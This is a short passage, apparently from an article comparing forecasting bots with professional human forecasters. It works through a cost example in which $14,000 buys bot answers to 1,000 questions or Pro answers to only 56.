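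At the prices supposed here, an office with $14,000 and 1,000 questions could have the bot team answer all of them or have the Pros answer 56. If the two teams are within 5 points of each other, choosing the Pros makes sense only if their answers to those 56 questions are worth more than the bots' answers to the other 944.
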